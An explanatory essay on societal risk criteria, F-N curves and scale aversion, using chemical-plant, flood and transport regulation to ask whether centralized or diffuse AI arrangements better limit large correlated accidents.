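# Should AI Policy Treat One Large Accident as Worse Than Many Small Ones? Societal Risk Criteria and Centralized versus Diffuse AI

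## Accident size, accident frequency and the two AI arrangements

Societal risk is the risk of accidents that kill several people at once, as distinct from the risk to any one person. Engineers and safety regulators assess it for chemical plants, nuclear power stations, dams and flood defenses, and they repeatedly face the question of whether one accident that kills 1,000 people is worse than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook from TU Delft in the Netherlands, compares a major explosion with 1,000 separate traffic deaths. Some regulators' limits treat the explosion as worse, even though the death toll is the same.

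The question also matters for the choice between centralized and diffuse AI. AI is centralized when one or very few organizations develop or run the most capable systems, and diffuse when many independent organizations or people develop, hold or run them. A common view is that centralized AI would fail rarely but perhaps very badly, while diffuse AI would fail more often but in small ways. If that view is right, and if a large accident is worse than many small ones with the same total toll, then there is a reason to prefer diffuse AI.

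### Individual risk, societal risk and expected deaths

Individual risk is the chance that a hazard kills one particular person, usually within a year. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), describes how analysts work it out for an industrial plant. They estimate how often each important failure could happen, how much gas or radioactivity would escape, and how it would affect a hypothetical person at a given spot, allowing for the weather and whether the person is indoors. Then they add up the chances of death from all the failures.

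Expected deaths are the average number of deaths per year, calculated by multiplying each accident's frequency by its size and adding the results. Safety engineers also call this sum the expectation value or the potential loss of life. If everyone in a group runs the same individual risk, expected deaths equal that risk multiplied by the number of people, a shortcut given by the Norwegian university NTNU.

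Expected deaths can rise while individual risk stays fixed. TU Delft gives the example of a car with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing someone through a technical fault. If 1,000 people buy the car, the fault kills 0.01 people a year on average. If 10 million people buy it, the fault kills about 100 people a year.

The car kills people one at a time, though, and neither number reflects that a large accident kills many at once. Suppose each resident of a town of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of dying from a nearby factory, so expected deaths are 0.1 a year. The factory might kill one resident about every ten years, or it might harm nobody until it explodes and kills the whole town, an event expected once in 10,000 years on average. Individual risk and expected deaths are the same in both cases, and only the societal risk differs.

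For that reason regulators describe societal risk as a relationship instead of a single number. *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment* (O'Donnell, 2009), a Health and Safety Executive paper, defines it as the relationship between frequency and the number of people who suffer a specified level of harm from specified hazards. In principle, the Health and Safety Executive would count not only deaths but also the lost plant and land, the cost of the emergency, and the shock to social and political life. But it had no agreed method for putting these on one scale, so it used a simpler measure, the approximate chance per year of an accident that kills about a given number of people.

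### Drawing an F-N curve

An F-N curve collects such statements in one graph. Suppose a gas terminal (an invented one) can have three kinds of fatal accident.

| Accident | Deaths | Frequency per year | Expected deaths per year | F: yearly frequency of accidents at least this deadly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fire | 1 | 0.2 (once in 5 years) | 0.2 | 0.2105 |
| Tank fire | 10 | 0.01 (once in 100 years) | 0.1 | 0.0105 |
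| Gas explosion | 200 | 0.0005 (once in 2,000 years) | 0.1 | 0.0005 |

The last column holds the curve and is easiest to fill from the bottom. Only the explosion kills 200 or more people, so F at 200 is 0.0005. The tank fire and the explosion both kill 10 or more, so F at 10 is 0.01 plus 0.0005, or 0.0105. All three accidents kill at least one person, so F at 1 is 0.2105. With N, the number of deaths, on the horizontal axis and F on the vertical axis, the curve is a staircase that runs down to the right. It is flat from 11 to 200, because none of the terminal's accidents kills between 11 and 199 people, and it drops to zero beyond 200.

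Analysts usually draw both axes on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the value by ten. The distance from 1 death to 10 is then the same as from 10 to 100, and frequencies of once in five years and once in 2,000 years fit on the same graph. To find the frequency for a given size, say 50 deaths, the reader goes up from 50 to the curve and then across to the vertical axis. For the terminal this gives 0.0005 a year, so accidents that kill 50 *or more* happen once in 2,000 years. All of these accidents kill more than 50, because an accident killing exactly 50 can't happen at this terminal. If a curve falls one step for every step to the right, accidents become ten times rarer as they become ten times larger. Regulators who want a limit draw it on the same graph as a criterion line and check whether the curve rises above it.

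TU Delft's *Risk Curve* points out that the area under an F-N curve equals expected deaths. For the terminal, F is 0.2105 at one death, 0.0105 at each of the nine sizes from 2 to 10, and 0.0005 at each of the 190 sizes from 11 to 200. These add up to 0.4, which matches the total of the table's expected deaths column. Readers cannot check this by eye on logarithmic axes, because the axes compress the range from 11 to 200, where the line looks negligible but the area under it is about 0.1 deaths per year.

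A fuel depot could have the same small fires as the terminal and no gas explosion, but tank fires twice as often, once in 50 years. Its expected deaths would also be 0.4 a year. Its curve would lie slightly above the terminal's up to 10 deaths, then fall to zero, while the terminal's continues to 200. O'Donnell lists the expectation value as easy to understand but less informative than an F-N curve, and these two sites show why, since expected deaths alone can't distinguish them.

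### What scale aversion means

Someone who prefers the depot to the terminal purely because of how the deaths are distributed is scale averse. Rheinberger and Treich (2016) define this preference exactly in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, where they call it catastrophe aversion. One distribution of the number of deaths is more catastrophic than another if it is a mean-preserving spread of it, which means that some probability has been moved from a middling death toll to lower and higher tolls without changing the average. A scale-averse person prefers the less spread-out distribution, a scale-neutral person is indifferent, and a scale-accepting person prefers the more spread-out one.

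In symbols, the distribution *d* is more catastrophic than *d′* if E[f(*d*)] ≤ E[f(*d′*)] for every concave function f, meaning every function whose graph is straight or bends downward. Straight lines count as concave whether they rise or fall, so the condition can only hold if the two means are equal. The terminal is more catastrophic than the depot by this definition. If we treat the frequencies as yearly probabilities, we can turn the depot's distribution into the terminal's by splitting the depot's extra 1 in 100 chance of 10 deaths into a 1 in 2,000 chance of 200 deaths and a remaining chance of none.

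Rheinberger and Treich illustrate the definition with the American president and vice president, who must attend the same ceremony and can fly together or apart. Let p be the chance that a plane crashes. If they fly together, both die with probability p and neither dies otherwise. If they fly apart, exactly one dies with probability 2p(1 − p) and both die with probability p². Expected deaths are 2p either way. With an unrealistically high p of 1 in 100, flying together means a 1% chance of losing both. Flying apart cuts that to 0.01%, so a scale-averse person would send two planes, even though the chance of losing at least one rises from 1% to 1.99%.

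A country separates its two leaders mainly so that one is left to govern, but the formal definition treats all people as interchangeable. Rheinberger and Treich also discuss a case that the economist Thomas Schelling imagined in 1968, in which a family of four must choose among four aircraft, one of them defective. Each member has a 1 in 4 chance of dying however the family splits up. Schelling thought they should fly together. Either everyone would then live or nobody would be left to mourn, so the family would almost certainly avoid bereavement. Expected deaths are one in either case, but here the more catastrophic distribution looks like the sensible choice, so the definition describes an attitude to risk without showing that it is the right one.

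If 1,000 people are certain to die, whether in one accident or in many, the distribution of total deaths is the same, so a preference about its spread can't favor either case. Rheinberger and Treich therefore compare many independent risks of one death each with a single risk that strikes everyone together. For example, 1,000 people might each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying this year. If the risks are independent, there is about a 37% chance that nobody dies, a 37% chance that one person does, and a 26% chance that two or more do. The chance of more than ten deaths is about one in 100 million. If the risk is shared, there is a 99.9% chance that nobody dies and a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 do. The mean is one death in both cases.

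This definition also differs from the F-N curve in how deaths are grouped. The curve counts deaths separately for each accident, whereas Rheinberger and Treich count all the deaths in a population together, whether or not they share a cause, place or moment. The difference hardly matters for a single chemical plant, but it could matter a good deal for AI, because one flaw might cause thousands of separate small accidents in the same week. An F-N curve that plotted those accidents individually would show no large accidents, even if the week's total death toll was catastrophic.

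People easily confuse scale aversion with a wish to minimize the worst case, but a scale-averse person also cares about the second-worst and third-worst outcomes. Suppose option A kills either 100 people or nobody, with equal probability. Option B almost always kills 50, but it has a 1% chance of killing 110 and a 1.2% chance of killing nobody, which keeps the mean at 50. Someone who looks only at the largest possible toll picks A. Someone who penalizes each toll by its square picks B, since A's average penalty is 5,000 and B's is 2,566. The formal definition of scale aversion gives only a partial ordering, as Rheinberger and Treich stress, and it does not rank this pair because neither option is a spread of the other. A rule based on variance ranks every pair of options.

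Disliking unknown probabilities, which economists call ambiguity aversion, is another separate attitude. All the examples so far have had known probabilities. A scale-neutral person could still refuse to live beside a plant whose accident frequency nobody can estimate. Much of the unease about very capable AI is probably ambiguity aversion, since there is no record of large accidents from which to estimate a frequency. The two attitudes also do not reliably go together. Rheinberger and Treich report that in experiments on unlikely losses, people more often sought ambiguity than avoided it.

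### Four ways for AI to be centralized

"Centralized" can refer to the developers who train AI models, the model weights, the deployed models that hospitals, banks and employers use, or the computing infrastructure of chips and data centers. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Any of these four can be concentrated in a few hands while the others are spread widely.

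*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, considers merging all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most intellectual tasks) into one project. It suggests that many companies could still fine-tune the project's models, that is, train them further for their own purposes, and compete to sell access. Customers would then have a choice of sellers even though development was fully centralized.

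When a developer publishes a model's weights, control spreads to others, who can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can no longer monitor how they use it or cut off a malicious user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accordingly finds fundamental limits to how thoroughly anyone can safeguard open-weight models. But use may remain concentrated, because people may all download the same few models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which tracks downloads of open models, describes a highly concentrated market before late 2022, followed by a period in which market power spread out, although the models were free to download throughout.

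*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) defines algorithmic monoculture as a state in which a single algorithm makes all the decisions in some domain, such as hiring or lending. In a polyculture, different algorithms make different decisions. If a hundred independent employers all deploy one model to screen applicants, the organizations are diffuse but their decision-making is a monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan warn against concluding that monoculture is bad from the comparison with farming, where one disease can destroy a field planted with a single crop. The comparison raises the possibility of a similar problem with algorithms, but someone still has to show that it exists.

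Ownership of AI hardware is more concentrated than its use. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent it from cloud companies, and SpaceX, which has an AI developer of its own, rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. Rival developers can thus depend on the same supplier. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It also estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world total at the end of 2025.

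Spreading out the machines does not necessarily spread out the power to develop AI either. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) predicts that leading companies will train single models across many sites to get around local electricity shortages, and that this will entrench their lead. It also says that outsiders could build advanced systems through decentralized training, in which many parties pool their own chips, perhaps including consumer graphics cards. Early evidence for this approach was thin. INTELLECT-2, which received its final training this way, seemed to perform worse than the model it was based on.

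The phrase "diffuse AI" can therefore mislead. Anyone who argues that diffuse AI keeps accidents small has to say which of the four is diffuse, because a flaw in a shared model is present at every company that has installed it, and a power failure in a shared data center stops unrelated models at the same time.

### The value judgment and the factual question

How much worse deaths are when they happen all at once is a question of value. Two people could agree on every number for the gas terminal and the fuel depot and still choose differently, and no accident statistics could prove either of them wrong.

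The distribution of deaths under each AI arrangement is a question of fact, but nobody has a list of accidents for either one. The 1,000 independent risks described earlier could come from 1,000 organizations, each running an AI system with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a failure that kills one person. If the systems fail independently, the chance of more than ten deaths in a year is 1 in 100 million. If they all run the same model and a single flaw makes every copy fail at once, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that 1,000 people die together, the same as with one centralized system that could kill that many. Even an extremely scale-averse person would then have no reason to prefer the diffuse arrangement. Evidence is needed to determine how often separate systems actually fail together.

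The two arrangements may also differ in expected deaths. Scale aversion, as Rheinberger and Treich define it, applies only to comparisons between distributions with the same mean. If diffuse AI killed three people a year on average and centralized AI killed one, a scale-averse person would still have to decide how many extra deaths a year to accept for diffuse AI's narrower spread.

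## How safety regulators make limits stricter for larger accidents

The usual formula for a criterion line on an F-N graph is

F(N) ≤ C / N^a

Here F(N) is the height of the site's curve at N deaths. C is the anchor, the highest frequency the regulator tolerates for accidents with at least one death. The power *a* is the slope, which sets how fast the tolerated frequency falls as accidents get larger.

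With a slope of 1, an accident ten times larger must be ten times rarer. TU Delft calls this line risk neutral because frequency and number of deaths carry equal weight. With a slope of 2, an accident ten times larger must be 100 times rarer. TU Delft calls this line risk averse and attributes the steeper slope to the public's dislike of large death tolls.

A line can also have cut-offs, which end its sloping part at a fixed frequency (a horizontal cut-off) or a fixed number of deaths (a vertical cut-off). For example, the Dutch limit for chemical plants and similar sites has an anchor of 0.001 a year and a slope of 2. But *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability* (Spouge and Skjong, 2015), a survey for the European Maritime Safety Agency, lists it as applying only from 10 deaths upward. The anchor therefore only sets the height of the line, and the first limit on a Dutch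 site is 1 in 100,000 a year, for accidents that kill 10 or more.

The slope of the limit line can determine which of two sites looks worse. The invented gas terminal and fuel depot from the previous section both cause 0.4 expected deaths a year, but only the terminal can have an explosion that kills 200. Under a neutral line with an anchor of 0.1, the terminal exceeds the limit by a factor of at most 2.1 and the depot by 2.2, so the depot looks slightly worse. Under the Dutch line, the depot's tank fires are 2,000 times too frequent and the terminal's explosion 20,000 times, so the terminal looks ten times worse.

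Real sites are much safer than these two. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* (2009) gives an example curve for a plant whose worst accident would kill about 400 people and has a frequency of one in a billion per year. The Dutch line allows about six times that frequency for an accident of that size.

### The region between two lines

Many regulators draw two lines. They treat a risk above the upper line as unacceptable, except perhaps in exceptional circumstances, and a risk below the lower line as broadly acceptable. If a site's curve runs between the lines, its operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This usually means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would grossly exceed its benefit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) traces the approach to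 Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. It also reports criticism that the principle is vague, makes people too cautious and stifles innovation.

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020) recommends two such lines for moving natural gas on American railways, an upper one at 0.001/N and a lower one at 0.00001/N. Accidents that kill 100 or more people would be unacceptable if they were expected more often than 1 in 100,000 a year, and acceptable if expected less often than 1 in 10 million a year. Between those frequencies, the applicant would have to show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, and the regulator could still refuse.

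Costs matter in this middle region, and the usual cost calculation values each prevented death equally, whatever the size of the accident. Suppose an accident that would kill 100 people has a frequency of 1 in 1 million per year, and a new valve would halve it. The valve would prevent 0.00005 expected deaths a year. Spouge and Skjong put the value of preventing one death at about $7 million for shipping, so the valve is worth $350 a year. A valve that prevented the same number of expected deaths one at a time would be worth the same. A regulator can therefore draw steep lines and still give large accidents no extra weight in the region between those lines, unless the cost calculation includes a separate penalty for size.

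Not everyone sees a need for two lines. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's report argues that operators should always take every reasonable precaution, so there is no need to mark off a region where that duty applies. Dutch authorities also use a single line, as a reference value. According to TU Delft, they must give reasons for accepting a site whether it falls above or below the line. The Dutch limit is numerically very strict, but it is less severe in practice because a site can legally exceed it.

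### National limits compared

The table shows the upper line where there are two. The figures in the fourth and fifth columns are yearly frequencies.

| Criterion | Upper limit on F(N) | Slope | At 10 deaths | At 1,000 deaths | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, hazardous sites | 0.001/N², from 10 deaths | 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion | Reference value; authorities must justify exceeding it |
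| Flanders, hazardous sites | 0.01/N², 10 to 1,000 deaths | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | Listed as in use in 2015 |
| Denmark, hazardous sites | 0.001/N² | 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion | Proposed in a 2009 report, not necessarily the agencies' view |
| Denmark, road tunnels | 0.4/N² | 2 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 2.5 million | Listed as in use in 2015 |
| Switzerland, fixed sites and tunnels | – | – | – | 1 in 1 billion | Set by the Federal Office for the Environment |
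| Hong Kong, hazardous sites | 0.001/N, 1 to 1,000 deaths | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | Listed as in use in 2015 |
| United States, liquefied gas sites | 0.001/N | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | Standard of the National Fire Protection Association |
| Britain, road transport of dangerous goods | 0.1/N | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Listed as in use in 2015 |
| Britain, Health and Safety Executive | 1 in 5,000 at 50 deaths | none | – | – | Guidance |

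Dam regulators in the United States and Canada have their own lines. The Dutch row describes the rules before the Environment and Planning Act of 2024 reorganized them, so it is not a guide to current Dutch law.

At 10 deaths, the British transport limit is 1,000 times more lenient than the Dutch limit for hazardous sites. At 1,000 deaths it is 100,000 times more lenient, because the British line has a slope of 1 and the Dutch line a slope of 2. Such a difference in slope can make regulators who roughly agree about moderate accidents disagree enormously about very large ones. Risktec's *Societal risk criteria*, a short article by a safety consultancy, says the Dutch line is so restrictive that its merits are in question. But the Swiss limit for 1,000 deaths is the same as the Dutch one.

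The last row is a single point. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive proposed to treat an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The Dutch limit at 50 deaths is 1 in 2.5 million, which is 500 times stricter. A single point has no slope, so it doesn't show how much rarer an accident with 1,000 deaths should be. A neutral line through the point gives a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for such an accident, and a line with a slope of 2 gives 1 in 2 million. The invented terminal fails the British test because it has an accident with 50 or more deaths once in 2,000 years. The depot passes no matter how often its tank fires kill 10 people, because the test covers only accidents that kill 50 or more.

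Regulators regard a risk as acceptable if it falls below a lower line. Drawing on a survey by Ehrhart and colleagues, Koessler and colleagues find that these lines run from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100 billion a year for accidents with 1,000 deaths. Britain's rules for transporting dangerous substances are at the lenient end and the Swiss rules are at the strict end. Spouge and Skjong's lower line for British transport works out at 1 in 10 million instead. Even if they are right, the range hardly changes, because they put the lower line for Italian road tunnels at 1 in 1 million. Regulators thus differ by a factor of about 100,000 over what is acceptable, and by about as much over what is unacceptable.

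The Danish report seems to overstate how far European practice has converged. It reviewed Finland, Flanders, France, Germany, Iceland, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, and concluded that they had converged on an anchor of 0.001 a year and a slope of 2. Six years later, Spouge and Skjong found no F-N line for hazardous sites in France or the United Kingdom, and a Flemish line ten times more lenient than the Dutch one. Across industries, they found no consistency in the lines' range, slope or height.

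Some of the variation makes sense because societies accept more risk from activities with larger benefits, so an anchor that suits a road network may not suit a warehouse. When Dutch authorities applied their line for hazardous sites to the area around Schiphol airport, the risk was far above it. Spouge and Skjong conclude that the line was unsuitable for airports, not that Schiphol was unacceptable. That may be right, but a limit does little to restrain important activities if regulators set it aside whenever one of them exceeds it. A more principled approach is to fix in advance how the anchor rises with the benefit. A British advisory committee did this for ports in 1991 by scaling the line with the tonnage of hazardous cargo, and one oil and gas company scales its lines with the value of the assets.

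Regulators also have to choose what the line applies to. The Dutch line for transporting dangerous goods is set at 0.01/N² per kilometer, so longer routes are allowed more frequent accidents. Suppose a 10-kilometer route and a 100-kilometer route each have accidents that kill 10 or more people once in 500 years. The short route breaks its limit of once in 1,000 years, while the long route easily meets its limit of once in 100 years. The Federal Railroad Administration's report recommends judging the whole route for this reason. A regulator writing such a limit for AI would similarly have to choose whether to apply it to each system, each company or the whole industry.

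Spouge and Skjong describe a movement away from F-N lines. Regulators do not use many of these lines in practice, or treat them only as a guide to where cheap safety improvements might exist. Spouge and Skjong recommend using the lines for shipping only as a guide too. So a defender of steep limits for AI can cite real precedents, but can't claim that safety regulators agree on an extra penalty for larger accidents.

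### How the slope relates to the weight of an accident

A criterion line limits how often accidents may happen, while a harm score gives each accident a weight. The score here counts an accident with N deaths as N^b, where *b* is the severity exponent. With an exponent of 1, the score is the number of deaths. With an exponent of 2, an accident that kills 1,000 people scores 1 million, as much as a million accidents that kill one person each. The expected disutility is the sum of each accident's score multiplied by its yearly frequency.

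For a site that can have only one kind of accident, a criterion line with a slope of *a* is the same rule as a cap on expected disutility with a severity exponent of *a*. If that accident kills N people with frequency F, the line requires F to be at most C/N^a. This is equivalent to requiring F × N^a, the site's expected disutility, to be at most C.

Most sites can have accidents of many sizes. Suppose a site's curve runs exactly along a criterion line, so its risk is the maximum the regulator allows. We can divide its accidents into tenfold bands, such as 10 to 100 deaths and 100 to 1,000. Accidents in each band are 10^a times less frequent than those in the band below, but ten times larger, which multiplies their scores by 10^b. Each band therefore contributes 10^(b − a) times as much to expected disutility as the band below it. If *b* equals *a*, every band contributes equally.

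The table below shows this calculation for the Dutch line. It treats the number of deaths as continuous, which makes little difference above 10 deaths.

| Deaths | Accidents per year | Contribution if b = 1 | Contribution if b = 2 | Contribution if b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | about 1 in 100,000 | 0.00018 | 0.0046 | 0.18 |
| 100 to 1,000 | about 1 in 10 million | 0.000018 | 0.0046 | 1.8 |
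| 1,000 to 10,000 | about 1 in 1 billion | 0.0000018 | 0.0046 | 18 |

The column for an exponent of b = 1 gives expected deaths, and the lowest band accounts for 90% of those from accidents that kill 10 or more people. Someone who only wants to save as many lives as possible would see little reason to be so strict about accidents with thousands of deaths. With an exponent of 2, each band is equally bad, so the Dutch line suits someone who weighs deaths that way. With an exponent of 3, almost all the expected disutility comes from the largest possible accidents, and the line is far too lenient toward them.

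Even when the slope and the exponent are equal, the total depends on the largest possible accident, because each further tenfold band adds another 0.0046. For a chemical plant, the number of people within reach of the gas cloud puts an upper bound on the size of an accident. An upper bound is much harder to set for an AI system that operates worldwide.

Despite the equality between bands, the line and the score can rank two sites differently. A regulator checks the line separately at each accident size, whereas the score, expected disutility, is a sum over all sizes.

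### Where the aversion factors came from

F-N lines began with nuclear power. Ale (2014), in *Better science does not make decisions easier*, recalls how Dutch analysts came to borrow them for the chemical industry. To keep the calculations manageable, analysts chose a limited number of accident scenarios to represent a plant and divided the total probability of failure among them. They plotted each scenario's frequency against its deaths and got a cloud of points whose shape depended heavily on how they had divided the scenarios. If an analyst splits one scenario into ten similar ones, each new point has a tenth of the original frequency, although the plant is just as dangerous.

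A cumulative curve avoids this problem because it adds the ten frequencies back together. F. R. Farmer had presented such a curve in a 1967 paper on the safety and siting of nuclear reactors, and the Dutch authorities adopted it. By then, Ale writes, people in the field accepted that multiplying probability by consequence was not enough, and that the probability of accidents had to fall more than proportionally as the consequences grew.

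Researchers disagreed about how much more weight large accidents should get. In the years after Farmer's paper, Wilson proposed scoring an accident by the square of its deaths, Ferreira and Slesin suggested the cube, and Griesmeyer and Okrent used an exponent of only 1.2. An accident that kills 1,000 people would count as much as about 4,000 separate deaths with an exponent of 1.2, 1 million with the square, and 1 billion with the cube. To avoid deaths in groups of 1,000, a regulator would therefore accept about four times as many expected deaths in single-death accidents with an exponent of 1.2, and a million times as many with the cube.

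Ferreira and Slesin drew on accident statistics. The equal contribution of tenfold bands suggests how a severity exponent can be inferred from such data. If a society spent money on safety until accidents of every size troubled it equally, the slope of its graphed accident record would equal its severity exponent.

Griesmeyer objected to inferring people's values from accident statistics. The objection is strong because large accidents may be rare for reasons unrelated to what people want. Few places hold enough people, or enough toxic gas, for an accident to kill thousands, and large earthquakes are naturally much rarer than small ones. Where safety spending does affect the statistics, they still depend on what the measures cost as well as on how much people dislike large accidents. If preventing large accidents is cheap and preventing small ones is expensive, even a society that is neutral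 about accident size will have few large accidents.

A Dutch advisory committee on flood defenses took a different route to a penalty for size, although it too relied on accident statistics. It assumed that they reflect what society has come to accept, and used them to judge how much risk people tolerate from voluntary and involuntary activities. For the size of accidents, it added a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean. Its criterion, as TU Delft sets it out, is

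E(N) + k × σ(N) ≤ 100 × β

E(N) is the expected number of deaths per year nationwide from the activity, and σ(N) is the standard deviation, which measures how much the yearly toll varies. The committee proposed a value of 3 for *k*, the aversion factor. The policy factor β is higher for activities that people choose and benefit from. In the committee's matching limits for individual risk, β is 100 for mountain climbing, 1 for driving a car, 0.1 for flooding and 0.01 for living near a factory.

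TU Delft illustrates the penalty with two systems. The first has a 1 in 100 chance per year of killing one person, and the second has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing 100. Both have 0.01 expected deaths a year, but the standard deviation is about 0.1 for the first and about 1 for the second. (TU Delft prints the first standard deviation as 0.0099, about a tenth of the correct value.) Adding three standard deviations to the expected deaths (*k* = 3) gives about 0.31 and 3.01, so the system with the large accident counts as roughly ten times worse.

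This criterion contains no squared number of deaths, but it leads to a line with a slope of 2. For a rare accident that kills N people with probability P, the standard deviation is very close to N × √P. If the country has M independent sites with the same risk, the standard deviation of the national toll is √M times as large. Expected deaths are small by comparison, so we can ignore them. The criterion then becomes

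k × √M × N × √P ≤ 100 × β

Dividing by everything except √P and squaring both sides gives

P ≤ (100 × β / (k × √M))² / N²

The square of the bracketed expression is the anchor C, and the N² in the denominator makes the slope 2. TU Delft notes that the formula gives the Dutch limit for hazardous sites when there are 1,000 sites, *k* is 3 and β is 0.03. The anchor is then (3/94.9)², or 0.001.

In this derivation, the Dutch slope comes from measuring spread by the standard deviation, not from any finding about public opinion. The anchor depends on the number of sites. With ten times as many sites, each must be ten times safer, because the committee wanted to limit the risk to the whole country. The anchor also assumes that sites fail independently. If all 1,000 sites always failed together, the standard deviation would grow with the number of sites instead of its square root, and the same reasoning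 would give an anchor of 0.000001, which is a thousand times stricter.

TU Delft also applies the formula to the roughly 100 areas of the Netherlands enclosed by dikes. With β at 0.1, the limit on societal risk is 0.11/N², about 110 times more lenient than the limit for chemical plants. A separate limit on individual risk requires each area to flood less often than once in 10,000 years, assuming a flood kills 10% of the people it reaches. The societal limit becomes the stricter of the two when a flood would kill more than about 33 people, and it tightens with the square of the death toll.

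Dutch policy has applied this penalty inconsistently. Jongejan (2008), in *How safe is safe enough?*, compared the country's industrial and flood safety policies and found that the limits for industry penalized large death tolls, while the cost-benefit analyses for flood defenses counted deaths linearly. The government therefore used a slope of 2 for chemical plant explosions and a severity exponent of 1 for floods, which could kill far more people.

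## Reasons for and against giving large accidents extra weight

Someone who values every life equally can still think that one accident with 1,000 deaths is worse than 1,000 accidents with one death each. Accidents also injure people, bankrupt firms and make work for hospitals, courts and insurers. If this other harm grows faster than the number of deaths, total harm does too, and regulators have a reason to give large accidents extra weight.

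### Indirect harm and the capacity to recover

Communities recover from an accident by relying on what it left intact. After a house fire, neighbors take the family in, an insurer pays for the house and a court settles any dispute about blame. Rheinberger and Treich point out that an extreme event could destroy these institutions. Courts would probably not be working after a large asteroid strike, and the Maldives could not fully insure against the sinking of their islands. Even a much smaller accident may cost more than the company responsible can pay. Limited liability then leaves some victims without compensation and weakens the company's incentive to prevent such accidents, since its owners bear only part of the loss.

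We can work out how much indirect harm a given severity exponent implies. Rheinberger and Treich report that the US Environmental Protection Agency valued each prevented death at about $8 million, which puts the direct cost of 1,000 deaths at $8 billion. An exponent of 1.2 makes an accident with 1,000 deaths about four times as bad as 1,000 separate deaths, so its indirect harm would have to be worth about $24 billion. An exponent of 2 requires about $8 trillion, roughly a quarter of what the American economy produces in a year. A chemical disaster could conceivably do $24 billion of indirect harm, but it is hard to see how one that kills 1,000 people could do $8 trillion. (Both figures assume that a single death causes no indirect harm. If it does, they are higher.)

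The argument doesn't fit a smooth curve well either. If a region's hospitals can treat 200 burn patients at once, each patient gets about the same care whether there are 15 or 150, and care gets worse only beyond 200. This suggests giving extra weight to accidents that exceed some local capacity, whereas an exponent above 1 adds extra weight from the second death onward.

### Sunstein's three problems

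The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued for a size penalty using much larger numbers. He imagined three environmental problems, each with 200 expected deaths. The first has a 1 in 1 million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has an even chance of killing 400 people or nobody, and the third is certain to kill 200. Rheinberger and Treich report that Sunstein would give priority to the first, which could kill about two-thirds of the American population. He thinks such a loss is much more than a million times worse than losing 200 people, and he worries that governments would put it last because people neglect unlikely harms. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) had already proposed that regulators take special precautions against the worst-case scenario when catastrophic outcomes are possible.

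His judgment about the 200 million is hard to reject. A country that loses 200 people carries on much as before, while one that loses two-thirds of its population may be unable to feed or govern the rest. (Extinction is a special case because it would also prevent all later generations.) But an exponent slightly above 1 is enough to express this judgment. An exponent of 1.1 makes the loss of 200 million people about four times as bad as a million separate losses of 200, and 1.2 makes it about 16 times as bad. With an exponent of 1.1, an accident that kills 1,000 people is only twice as bad as 1,000 accidents that kill one person each.

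Sunstein's reasoning is also little help with his other two problems. Society can recover from 400 deaths about as well as from 200, so the even chance of 400 should be barely worse than the certain 200. Raising deaths to the power of 1.1 makes the gamble 7% worse, while squaring them makes it twice as bad. One can therefore agree with Sunstein about national collapse without accepting the Dutch line for chemical plants.

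### Public consent

Regulators also need the public to accept their authority, and one disaster may damage that acceptance more than hundreds of separate deaths. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission observed, in a passage quoted by Rheinberger and Treich, that the public seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than rare severe ones, even when the small ones did much more harm in total. On this argument, an agency that ignores this difference in public reaction will lose the acceptance it needs to do its job.

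Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, offers a related defense of public opinion. She accepts that people misjudge probabilities and choose inconsistently, but she doesn't think this disqualifies their views. She argues that governments let consumers buy toothpaste even if those consumers misjudge how well it works, and that experts have biases too. She also argues that much of what worries people, such as a lack of control over a hazard, has little to do with the probability of death.

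People can dislike a shared risk because it takes away their control, whatever its size. Linnerooth-Buyer points out that someone might prefer 1,000 independent risks to one shared risk because they dislike mass death, or because they do not want one event to decide everyone's fate. She considers the second reason, a wish for control, easier to defend morally, since it does not imply that a life is worth more when others end at the same time. It is a poor reason for a severity exponent, however, because people can also lack control over small risks. A driver has some control over the risk of a crash, but a patient has little over the AI system that a small local hospital uses, even if it could harm only a few people.

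An appeal to consent can justify only the weights that people want. Most experiments on the question find that people don't want an extra penalty for large accidents, and if so, the same appeal supports a neutral line. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was describing which hazards people tolerate, and that may depend more on familiarity and control than on death tolls.

### Equal weight for every death

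A death is no worse for the victim or the victim's family when strangers die in the same accident. If lives have equal value, a regulator should value every prevented death equally. Linnerooth-Buyer cites the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, who thought officials had a moral obligation to "save as many lives as possible", which rules out giving large accidents extra weight.

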